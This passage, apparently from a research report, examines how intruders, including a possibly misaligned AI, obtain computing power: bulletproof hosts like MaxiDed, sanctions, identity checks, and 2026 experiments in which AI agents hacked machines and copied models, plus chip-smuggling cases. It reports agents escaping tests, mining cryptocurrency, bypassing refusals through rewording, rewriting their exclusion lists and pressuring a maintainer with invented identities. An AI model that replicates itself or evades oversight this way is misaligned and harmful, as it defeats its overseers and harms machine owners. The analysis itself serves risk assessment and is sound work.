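An intruder with money can rent a server instead of hijacking one. Ordinary hosting firms may close an account that draws complaints, so some criminals turn to bulletproof hosts, which ignore or resist them. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down a large bulletproof host, MaxiDed, and seized more than seven years of its records. MaxiDed sold criminals the use of servers at 394 legitimate hosting firms and had no network of its own.

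### How MaxiDed worked

Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues analysed MaxiDed's customer and payment database in *Platforms in Everything* (2019). They had good reason to trust the database, because it matched what police had intercepted while tapping the company's main server for over two years.

MaxiDed was a marketplace for outside sellers, or merchants, who copied server offers from legitimate hosts, added a markup and listed them under MaxiDed's name. For each offer, the merchant marked which of 12 kinds of abuse the customer could commit, such as spamming or running a counterfeit pharmacy. The customer paid in advance. MaxiDed kept 20%, and the merchant used the rest to rent the server from the host.

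Permission for abuse cost less than earlier researchers had assumed. The median price of a dedicated server (a whole machine for one customer) was $146 a month with permission and $95 without. MaxiDed kept about $29 of the $146, which left the merchant $117 to pay the host and make a profit. Across all types of server, the median price rose with the risk, from $50 without permission for abuse to $174 for the riskiest activities.

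MaxiDed was a small business. Only 6,782 customers ever bought anything, and they paid $3.4 million in total, or about $500 each. Its database held about 308,000 accounts, but many looked artificial. At its peak, MaxiDed managed only 1,620 servers. Merchants offered 14,931 packages that allowed abuse and sold about a fifth of them, so MaxiDed had more servers to offer than customers wanted.

### Who knew what the servers were for

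MaxiDed's staff knowingly allowed criminal use of its servers. When one of the researchers posed as a customer and asked for servers to spread malware and control hijacked computers, the staff replied that they allowed this but didn't advertise it. The merchants knew at least which kinds of abuse they had agreed to. Nobody had to deceive or threaten the staff or the merchants, because both were working for payment.

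Most merchants seem to have rented from the legitimate hosts as ordinary retail customers, without a reseller agreement. Hosts generally forbid spam and attacks in their terms of service, so a merchant who accepted those terms for a criminal customer presumably deceived the host. Some hosts may not have checked carefully, and Noroozian and colleagues suspect that merchants decided which abuse to allow partly based on what each host tended to overlook.

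Outsiders had little chance of tracing a server back to MaxiDed. The researchers checked a sample of servers at 22 reputable hosts, and for 76% of the servers, public address records did not show that the host had passed the address on to anyone else. A victim who complained would therefore have reached that host, which could shut the server down but might never learn who was using it.

Hosts often shut servers down, but this made renting them only slightly more expensive. They ended 2,656 leases early, about 19% of all the servers MaxiDed supplied. MaxiDed gave no refunds, so its customers bore the loss, but they kept it small by renting for short periods. Customers in the riskiest group typically rented for a month and lost six days when a host cut them off. If a customer rented 100 servers for a month at $174 each and hosts shut down 19 of them six days early, the customer would lose about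 $660 of a $17,400 bill, or less than 4%, and would have to set up replacements.

### The search for a chokepoint

Noroozian and colleagues looked for a chokepoint among everyone MaxiDed depended on. Fifteen hosts supplied half of the abuse-permitting servers it sold. If all 15 had refused, they would have disrupted many customers at once, but the merchants had hundreds of other hosts to use. The two biggest merchants shared only five of the 15, which suggests that no single host was essential.

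The merchants were a better target. Two of the 14 supplied 89% of the packages that allowed abuse and made 70% of the sales, according to the paper's detailed results (its discussion section says 94%). But probably nobody outside MaxiDed had identified them before police seized the database.

Payment firms could also have hurt MaxiDed in its early years. WebMoney, an online payment service, handled 44% of MaxiDed's revenue over the whole period. PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use in 2015, and the company dropped it in early 2018. But by then bitcoin had brought in 39% of all revenue and was catching up with WebMoney. MaxiDed had also added eight more cryptocurrencies.

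The remaining possible weak point was the company's thin profits. MaxiDed made a profit of about $281,000 in seven years, before staff and office costs, so a 9% rise in its other costs would have wiped that out. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that raising costs even slightly might make such a business unsustainable. The yearly accounts give some reason to doubt this.

| Period | MaxiDed revenue | MaxiDed profit | DepFile profit |
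|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | $883,000 | $630,000 | $86,000 |
| 2014–2016 | $1,768,000 | $142,000 | $2,708,000 |
| 2017–May 2018 | $744,000 | −$491,000 | $1,574,000 |

MaxiDed's operators also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service and major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile used servers from MaxiDed's merchants but never paid for them, and owed about $399,000. MaxiDed lost money in its last two years but stayed open, most likely because it gave free servers to DepFile, which was much more profitable. Higher costs would probably do more damage to a host whose only income was server rental.

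Police took the remaining option and shut down the marketplace itself, MaxiDed. This probably didn't stop its merchants, who lost little more than the money MaxiDed still owed them and could have moved to another marketplace.

### A host that ignored most complaints

A hosting company can be useful to criminals without seeking their business. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) examines the internal records of an unnamed Dutch company that ran its own data centre and had a reputation for tolerating abuse. The Dutch agency FIOD had raided the company in September 2020. Over nine years, the company received 1.3 million complaints and passed on 2.6% of them to the customer concerned.

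Even that percentage overstates how much the company did. A notice only tells the customer that somebody has complained, and the customer may be the criminal. The researchers found only four customers whom the company permanently cut off for abuse. All four cases involved denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic and also slow the network they come from.

The company did respond to complaints that could hurt its business, and to a few reporters it trusted.

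| Complaint | Share that led to a notice |
|---|---|
| Copyright, all reporters | 0.4% |
| Malware, phishing and password-guessing, all reporters | 8.6% |
| Phishing, from the takedown service Netcraft | 72% |
| Spam, from Spamhaus | 60% |
| Servers controlling hijacked computers, from Spamhaus | 84% |

Spamhaus publishes a list of abusive internet addresses that many email systems use to block mail. It can list the entire network of a host that ignores it, and then innocent customers can't send email either. In 2011, the hosting company told one customer that it hadn't cared when Spamhaus listed that customer's addresses, but that the listing now covered everyone on the network. This is coercion in the sense used earlier, and it worked on a seller who ignored almost everyone else. Netcraft couldn't make such a threat, but it checked its reports carefully and followed them up.

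Pressure didn't always last. In December 2014, the company shut down all the servers of a reseller (a customer who rented them out to others) because the servers were being used for scans and password attacks. The reseller replied that it had never received the complaints and wanted to carry on. After some back-and-forth, the company let it.

Bijmans and colleagues argue that "bulletproof" is the wrong word for such a company, since it implies that the company intends to help criminals, which outsiders can't observe. The records suggest the firm did as little as it could get away with. The difference may not matter much to an intruder, since both kinds of host take the money without asking what the server is for. The company was still in business in 2025, five years after the raid.

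### Sanctions and seizures, 2025–2026

Governments have recently tried to isolate bulletproof hosts with sanctions, which bar people and firms in the sanctioning country from dealing with them. Sanctions put pressure on the banks, data centres and network operators that a host needs, but its criminal customers can ignore the sanctions. In February 2025, the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the LockBit ransomware gang.

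The EU sanctioned the hosting company Stark Industries Solutions in May 2025. Stark had opened two weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and webhosting.today (2026) lists Russian state hackers and the criminal group FIN7 among the users of its servers. After the sanctions, Stark's owners transferred the servers to a new Dutch company, WorkTitans, and researchers confirmed that the physical machines were the same. KrebsOnSecurity reported the evasion on 11 September 2025, less than four months after the sanctions, though the transfer itself may have taken much less time.

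The servers ran until May 2026, when FIOD seized 800 of them and arrested two men. Security Affairs' *Dutch authorities dismantle hosting network allegedly used for cyberattacks and disinformation* reports that investigators allege one Dutch firm took over much of Stark's equipment while another kept it connected to the internet. If that is right, Stark needed new helpers to survive the sanctions and found them in a country where police could reach both the helpers and the machines. The sanctions made helping Stark a crime, which gave FIOD a reason to act even though the service had kept running.

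Aeza Group, a Russian host, followed a similar course. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* announced sanctions in July 2025 against the company, two affiliates and four of its leaders. Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups* reports that by 19 November, officials were accusing Aeza of rebranding and moving its equipment through front companies. The US and Britain then sanctioned one of the alleged fronts, Hypercore.

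On the same day, the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host, and three of its managers. The Record identifies Media Land's general director as the man known online as "Yalishanda", and says a colleague allegedly collected customers' payments and coordinated with criminals. KrebsOnSecurity's *Meet the World's Biggest 'Bulletproof' Hoster* (2019) had already given clues to Yalishanda's identity and said he had been in the business for at least ten years. This exposure evidently didn't put him out of business over the next six years.

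Britain's National Crime Agency (2025) expected the Media Land sanctions to make it harder for criminals to plan attacks and profit from them. The Stark and Aeza cases suggest that any such effect would be brief. Both hosts seem to have found new company names within months, and it isn't clear that their customers noticed much interruption. On this evidence, no single bulletproof host is a chokepoint. Seizing machines does more than sanctioning their owner, because replacing 800 servers costs much more than changing a company name. But police can seize servers only in countries that cooperate, and Media Land's managers are in Russia.

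### Identity checks for cloud customers

Unlike sanctions, which target the seller, identity checks target the buyer. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed making these checks compulsory for much of the cloud industry. The rule would have required US firms that rent out servers, storage and networking over the internet, along with their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The Secretary of Commerce could have exempted some providers and restricted customers from particular countries.

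A second part of the rule would have required providers to report any deal with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Providers would have had a year after the rule became final to set up their checks (Mondaq, 2024). Commerce had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that the AI part was based on.

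A US identity-check rule would have reached only part of MaxiDed's supply of abuse-permitting servers. Moldova had the most of these servers, followed by Russia and then the United States. Where the rule applied, the host would have checked the merchant who rented the server, and he might well have passed with a genuine passport. The criminal was MaxiDed's customer and never dealt with the host directly.

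The proposal tried to address this by including resellers, but most of MaxiDed's merchants don't appear to have had reseller agreements, so a host would have had no obvious reason to treat them as resellers. Official resellers can be just as opaque. One told the Dutch company that Bijmans and colleagues studied, "we can't control every client."

Making merchants give their real names could still have helped, because they would have been easier to find and the two who dominated MaxiDed's sales were hard to replace. Like a money mule, someone who rents servers to strangers under his own name also risks being the only person police can identify when one of them commits a crime. Fewer people would take that risk for a margin of a few dollars a month per server.

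Without a common rule, hosts differ widely in how much they know about their customers. MaxiDed asked customers where they lived but let them leave the answer blank, and it accepted cryptocurrencies designed to hide the payer. At the Dutch company, somebody opened 14,644 accounts in 2014 with one email address. The researchers linked no abuse to those accounts, but a company that checked its customers would presumably have stopped this much sooner. Customers turned away by a strict host can try a lax one, so checks that only some hosts carry out mostly change where people rent.

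### Can an AI rent its own server?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured some of the skills this would take. In April 2025 it introduced RepliBench, which tests whether a model could copy itself and keep the copies running without human help. Its 20 groups of tasks cover getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it there.

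In the first results, models could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. This fits the other evidence on this stage. Ordering a server is a routine online purchase, but an identity check requires something an AI doesn't have, such as a passport.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. So the steps that involve a seller were easier for these models than the purely technical steps that follow. The overall score combines identity checks with other tasks, so it can't show how much models improved at the checks.

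The chance of getting through the whole process can also differ from the 60% average. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. If it could try each step up to three times, it would succeed 77% of the time, assuming that one failure didn't make the next more likely. Whether a real agent would get three tries depends largely on the people and companies it dealt with. A provider that turned down a forged document might close the account or warn others. But an agent that failed at one provider could go to another, as people do.

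AISI cautions that the tests are simpler than the real actions and that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. The UK government likewise describes the findings as results of controlled tests, not an assessment of present risk. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes that there was no evidence at the time of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. However, models have improved considerably in the more than a year since these results, which probably understate what current models could do on the same tests.

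The tests also don't measure how often a real agent would face an identity check, and a model that fails every check can still rent from hosts that don't check identity. MaxiDed's customers chose a server, paid in advance and received it. An agent with some cryptocurrency could have done the same without persuading anyone, much as agents already buy information online.

### Cutting off a known customer

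A seller who doesn't care who his customers are needs no persuading to rent them a server. He can cut a customer off later only if he learns which server is causing trouble, and he needs a reason to do it. The Dutch company shows that a host can be indifferent to its customers' crimes but very sensitive to threats against its business. If a misaligned AI had visibly attacked people, governments would have a far stronger reason to make such threats than copyright complaints ever gave them.

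Government pressure had some effect on that company. The share of complaints about child sexual abuse material that led to a notice rose to 85% in 2020, as the Dutch justice ministry pressed hosts about such material. Police also forced the company to close one customer's image-sharing website, but only after four years of complaints. The company never dropped a customer over such material. Threats that take years to work would be of little use against a quickly spreading AI, and hosts in countries that protect them might not respond at all.

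MaxiDed's customers replaced lost servers easily because hosts acted one at a time, on separate complaints. If the 15 biggest hosts had acted on the same afternoon, half of the servers that allowed abuse could have gone offline before anyone found replacements. But someone would first have had to work out which servers belonged together, which was nearly impossible from outside because they looked like the unrelated accounts of ordinary customers.

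Renting servers therefore involves people more than it requires them, particularly since an intruder can also run on stolen machines, which the next section covers. The grade could be different for an AI that has to run its own large model. MaxiDed dealt in ordinary servers, which are enough for an agent that sends its requests to a commercial model elsewhere. Large models need specialised chips, and fewer firms rent those out in quantity, so a refusal from those firms would be harder to get around.

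Identity checks may be most useful after a host has removed a customer. A host can shut down a server without knowing who is behind it, but it has to recognise the customer to stop them from coming back. When the Dutch company cut off the reseller in 2014, it knew who the reseller was. An AI could return the next day under another name, or through a merchant with a valid passport, and the host wouldn't find out until the next complaint.

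## Running on stolen machines: the 2026 replication experiments

Intruders can hijack computers instead of renting them from a server firm, as criminals have done for decades. In 2026 two research teams tested whether AI agents could break into machines and run language models on them. The agents succeeded in both experiments, but only on machines that the researchers had made easy to break into and nobody was defending.

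### Botnets and covert mining

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls remotely. Torpig, which collected the banking passwords described earlier, was an example. Botnets are the simplest form of bypass, because the computers' owners don't agree to take part and usually don't notice.

Covert cryptocurrency mining steals computing power: the intruder's program performs calculations that earn new coins, while the machine's owner pays for the electricity. In one of the two experiments, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reproduced weaknesses that two such campaigns, Kinsing and TeamTNT, had used to break in. An AI agent may already have mined coins without permission. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba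 said in December 2025 that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency.

Cryptocurrency mining suits stolen machines because the work divides into small, independent pieces. An operator with 10,000 office computers can use all of them, and loses only 1% of his output if 100 owners remove the malware. A language model is harder to spread out because its parameters normally have to fit in the memory of one machine, or of several closely linked ones, and most office computers have too little memory for a capable model. Criminals have taken computing power in bulk with botnets, but this doesn't show that they can take the kind a large AI needs.

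### Palisade's self-copying agents

In May 2026 the security lab Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether an agent could both break into a machine and set up a working model on it. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) had scored such skills separately. Each run in the Palisade experiment started with an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. The agent had to find the flaw, take administrator control, copy a language model and its supporting software across, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

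| Agent | Model it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |

The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. The table covers the easiest comparison, in which every agent faced the same application. Against two further targets, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell to 9% and then 6%. The samples are small, so the true rate behind either 33% figure could plausibly lie between about 20% and 50%.

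Leaving out refusals makes sense if the aim is to learn what a willing agent could do. Refusals were also not a reliable barrier. Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could get past them, and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own, which stay with Anthropic and OpenAI. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 could install a weaker model on a hijacked machine, not whether it could copy itself.

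The frontier models rarely failed at breaking in. Opus 4, released in May 2025, took administrator control in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two (6%). Opus 4.6 took control slightly less often, in 97% of the runs it didn't refuse, so its higher rate of working copies came entirely from being better at copying the model and getting it to run. Those steps take ordinary system administration skills, which AI companies want their products to have, so the steps are unlikely to remain an obstacle for long.

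Palisade also let Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines in Canada, the US, Finland and India. From a single prompt, the agent broke into the second machine and started a copy there, which attacked the third machine, and so on. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that a copy can continue the attack, but not how often it would. If each step had a 33% chance of success, with one try at each, about 4% of chains would complete all three.

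The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator in which Palisade extends its results to an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. In the simulation, Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit. A simple calculation gives about the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the total grows by a factor of 1.81 each round and reaches 1.81^16, or roughly 13,000, after 16 rounds.

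That calculation treats every copy as equal to Opus 4.6, but the copies in the experiment were Qwen. If Opus kept working from the first machine while each Qwen copy succeeded at Qwen's best measured rate of 19%, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours, 200 times fewer than the calculation gives.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, built a worm, malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. One update was enough to keep out the WannaCry worm, but the Toronto worm used a language model to examine each machine and devise an attack to suit it. The model was an unmodified open-weight one from 2025, small enough to run on a single large graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers added software that kept the model's notes, supplied technical information and handled routine steps.

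Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and started copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). They give the first share as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm identified, not by the 33 machines.

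Only 306 of the 954 attempts across all the runs, about a third, ended in a new copy. The worm spread as far as it did because other copies tried again where one had failed. These retries took time, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network.

The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. The researchers set up three machines with such flaws, from April and May 2026, and gave the agents public information about them. The agents took control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can read new security notices might leave its victims only a few days to update their software, whereas WannaCry's victims had 59.

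In the main runs, the language model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated network, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs. These runs therefore did not test whether the worm could run on stolen GPUs. The researchers tested this separately by giving the agent administrator passwords for five machines with GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), the agent got the model running on the machine and launched a copy of the worm that used that model. Palisade's chain combined the break-in with running on the captured machine, but only for three steps and against targets that Palisade's researchers had chosen.

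### Weak targets, large files and scarce chips

Neither team tested anything like a well-run company network. Each of Palisade's applications had a single, easily exploited flaw and contained a password that led to administrator control, which is rare in real applications. The prompt also told the agent which machine to attack. On the Toronto network, every machine had at least one flaw and could reach every other machine.

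Air and colleagues reply that AI hacking skills are advancing separately and that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. That is fair, since copying was the harder part for most of their models. Guan and colleagues reply that the software flaws they used came from standard catalogues of weaknesses, including ones that attackers exploit in practice. They also argue that their core finding, a self-sustaining worm, doesn't depend on the limits of the current model. This claim is too strong, because a worm sustains itself only if its copies find new victims faster than owners remove them, and a network where every machine is vulnerable provides little evidence of that.

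The Toronto machines also had no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody responded to the worm, although it left traces that ordinary monitoring could have picked up. Guan and colleagues say they deliberately left out concealment and that an attacker could use the same model to devise ways of hiding. This is plausible, but neither experiment measured the ability to hide for days from people who are searching, which is a different task from breaking in.

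Experts who spoke to Live Science thought the copying would expose an agent. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection and more than two and a half hours over a 100-megabit one. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine on machines used for AI, and that their agents moved the files in several ways. They add that a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median intrusion goes undetected for ten days.

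Their reply is most convincing for servers that already run AI models, where another large download looks normal. But the ten-day figure comes from intrusions in general, and an owner may notice sooner if someone else's program occupies GPUs that cost tens of thousands of dollars. The Toronto design partly avoids the problem by putting the language model only on machines with suitable GPUs. The others run a smaller program that sends queries to the model on those machines.

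Finding enough suitable machines looks harder. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding GPU servers that an agent can reach and break into, although they think this will ease as capable models shrink and GPUs become more common. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them large enough to run the worm's model. Their estimate is rough, since the revenue and prices they quote imply 12 to 19 million, and it includes chips that an intruder could not take. If one in 10,000 of 15 million GPUs were vulnerable, an intruder could take 1,500.

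How much an agent gains by stealing GPUs instead of renting them depends on how many it needs. Air and colleagues put the rent for a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour. One would cost at most $48 a day, so an agent that steals it saves little money and mainly avoids dealing with a seller. Renting 1,500 would cost $13 million to $26 million a year, and to pay that, the agent would face all the difficulties of converting stolen money.

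To copy itself, a frontier model would also need to obtain its own weights from its developer and find far more computing power than one GPU provides. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that for that reason a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently copy itself. Air and colleagues answer that such a system might train a smaller model to imitate it, or use a different model instead.

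Using a different model could keep an attack going, but it's less clear that it would help a misaligned AI pursue its own goals. A copy of Qwen would not share those goals just because the AI had installed it. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the requests in the comparison above, so an AI that had avoided dealing with a person might still have to get around another model's refusals.

### What the owner can do

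An intruder needs no seller and no consent from the owner to start using a stolen machine, but can continue only until the owner disconnects it, wipes it or switches it off. The intruder therefore still depends on the owner's inaction, though not on their agreement.

Owners also have much more reason to act than hosting firms do, because an owner who removes an intruder gets their own equipment back, while a host that cuts off a criminal loses a paying customer. An intruder who steals a machine instead of renting one doesn't have to satisfy a seller, but depends on an owner who would remove them as soon as they were discovered.

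How quickly owners discover the intruder determines whether the copies multiply. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt produces a new copy, and *n* the number of attempts a copy makes before its owner evicts it. Each copy then leaves *p* × *n* successors on average, and their number grows only if

***p* × *n* > 1.**

If an attempt takes an hour, a copy with Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate would produce another in about three hours on average, and few owners would respond that fast. If owners take ten days, a copy gets 240 attempts, so the number of copies grows as long as more than one attempt in 240 succeeds. The success rate could be much lower against real machines, since most will have no suitable GPU or no flaw within reach. At one in 1,000, each copy would produce 0.24 new copies on average, and the outbreak would die out. Neither experiment measured the success rate on the open internet,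 so we can't tell from their results which rate is closer to the truth.

An owner who discovers the intruder needs to act from outside the machine, because software on a machine cannot protect it from someone with administrator control. The Toronto agents repeatedly rewrote a list of machines they were not supposed to attack. They stayed contained because the researchers enforced the limits from a system the agents could not reach, the one running the simulated machines. A cloud provider has the same advantage over a server that a customer has lost control of, so either the provider or the customer can end the intrusion.

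In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. They did so from a third party's machine they had taken over, according to the company's timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. JADEPUFFER's agent, by contrast, relied on servers its operator had provided. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to.

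Removing one copy doesn't end an outbreak. In the Toronto design, surviving copies can retake a machine after its owner has cleaned it, so the owner also has to close the way in. A single organisation could have disconnected all 33 machines on the Toronto network at once. If Palisade's four machines had belonged to strangers in four countries, each owner would have had to find the problem separately, or somebody would have had to trace the copies and warn the owners.

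Copies on machines without a GPU depend on the GPU machines to run the language model, so the owners of a few GPU servers could disable many copies elsewhere. Guan and colleagues note that a future worm could also use stolen access to commercial AI services or cloud accounts. It would then need fewer stolen GPUs, but would depend on companies that can close the accounts.

### When an able agent turns to a person

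Even an agent that can break into machines may find a person's help useful. According to the think tank IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), AISI reported in August 2026 that an agent in its cyber tests had invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused. Malicious code in a widely used project can reach many computers, so persuading one maintainer may take less effort than attacking those machines individually, but the attempt fails if the maintainer checks the code and rejects it.

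## Acquiring hardware: chip smuggling and laptop farms

An intruder can use a rented or hijacked server from anywhere because somebody else has already bought it, installed it and plugged it in. If the intruder wants its own machines, software isn't enough, and people have to sell, ship and receive the equipment, supply it with power and replace the parts that fail.

Several recent US prosecutions show how distant buyers and workers have dealt with this. Some involved Chinese customers whom US law barred from buying advanced AI chips, and others involved North Koreans who needed laptops in American homes. None of these cases followed a computer intrusion, but the people who wanted the machines were far away, had reason to hide and relied on paid helpers, much as an AI with stolen money would.

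### Hao Global

In October 2022 the US began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Three years later, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling such chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

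Hao Global was a front company, meaning one that buys in its own name for a hidden buyer. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said it "had virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). More than $50 million for the purchases came by wire from China, some of it from a Hong Kong logistics company, so Hsu didn't need capital. He provided false shipping papers and an American company that could place orders. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't include the amount he kept.

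Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, whose cases show that the trade may involve many more people. In Gong's case, intermediaries allegedly told sellers that the chips were for customers in the US or in countries that need no licence. People working for Gong then allegedly relabelled the chips in American warehouses with a fake company's name. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the chips for the Hong Kong firm and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China.

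Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider operation. Smugglers can lose goods to seizure at any warehouse or port. The Justice Department doesn't say how it first learned of the network.

On 8 December 2025, the day officials announced the case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). Chinese buyers had lacked only government permission. Even with that permission, an AI buying chips for itself would need a person or company to sign the order.

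### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026 prosecutors described a much larger scheme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names three defendants: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant.

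Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Sun's plea supports the account of his own role, but the claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China. The Justice Department gives a figure for diverted servers only for a few weeks in spring 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China.

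If the allegations are true, Liaw and Chang knew where the servers were going, while their colleagues on the manufacturer's compliance team, who were supposed to prevent illegal exports, received false documents. A hidden buyer doesn't have to fool a whole company if someone senior inside it wants the sale.

The compliance team wanted to see the servers, so false documents were no longer enough. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas for an audit in August 2025, after sending the real machines to China. The group allegedly used thousands of replicas in all, and Fortune (2026) reports that it organised a team on site to set them up and arranged the team's meals.

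The US Commerce Department carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Sun helped prepare replicas for it and lied to the inspecting officer, according to the indictment summarised in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Security cameras recorded him working in the warehouse. Prosecutors haven't said publicly what first made them suspicious. It may not have been the manufacturer's checks, since one commentator told Fortune (2026) that the compliance team had apparently not detected the scheme.

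### How front companies fail

The fronts in other cases were much simpler. Four people allegedly used a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which never handled a property sale, to buy chips for China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that they exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and received over $3.89 million from China. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200 chips.

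In a case against two people linked to the company ALX Solutions, a $28.5 million invoice named a customer in Singapore. The Sun (Malaysia) reports that no such company existed at the address, and that US export officers in Singapore could not confirm that the goods had arrived. The charges were allegations when the paper reported them.

Prosecutors charged Greg Lui, a California computer dealer, in autumn 2026 with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 H100 servers costing about $7.6 million and a packing list showing their shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. The indictment also relies on bank records, which allegedly show that two Malaysian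 shipping companies paid Lui's company more than $176 million in 2024.

These cases suggest that a front can last longer if the buyer spends more on it. A customer that exists only on an invoice is exposed as soon as an officer visits the address. The Southeast Asian company had executives, a warehouse and replica servers, and allegedly kept ordering until it had bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. But a more substantial front also involves more people who can see that something is wrong and might talk.

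Court records cover only the schemes that investigators found, so they can't show how often such schemes work. The total flow of smuggled chips could be much larger than the flow in these cases, and the average smuggler could be more careful than these defendants.

### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

The chip-smuggling cases end when the machines reach the customer, but Christina Chapman of Arizona kept machines running for people overseas.

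She helped North Korean IT workers who used stolen American identities to get remote jobs and earn money for their government. Companies normally send a new remote employee a laptop and expect it to connect from the country where the employee claims to live. A worker in Asia who claims to live in Arizona therefore needs someone in the US to receive the laptop and turn it on.

Chapman ran over 90 of these laptops at home, in what is known as a laptop farm, and kept notes on the company and false identity that went with each. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme* reports that she helped the workers get jobs at 309 US businesses and two international companies, using 68 stolen identities. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The scheme brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea together, according to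 the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

Fortune (2025) reports that she charged the North Koreans $176,850, about 1% of the total revenue, or $570 for each company. She was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison for the work.

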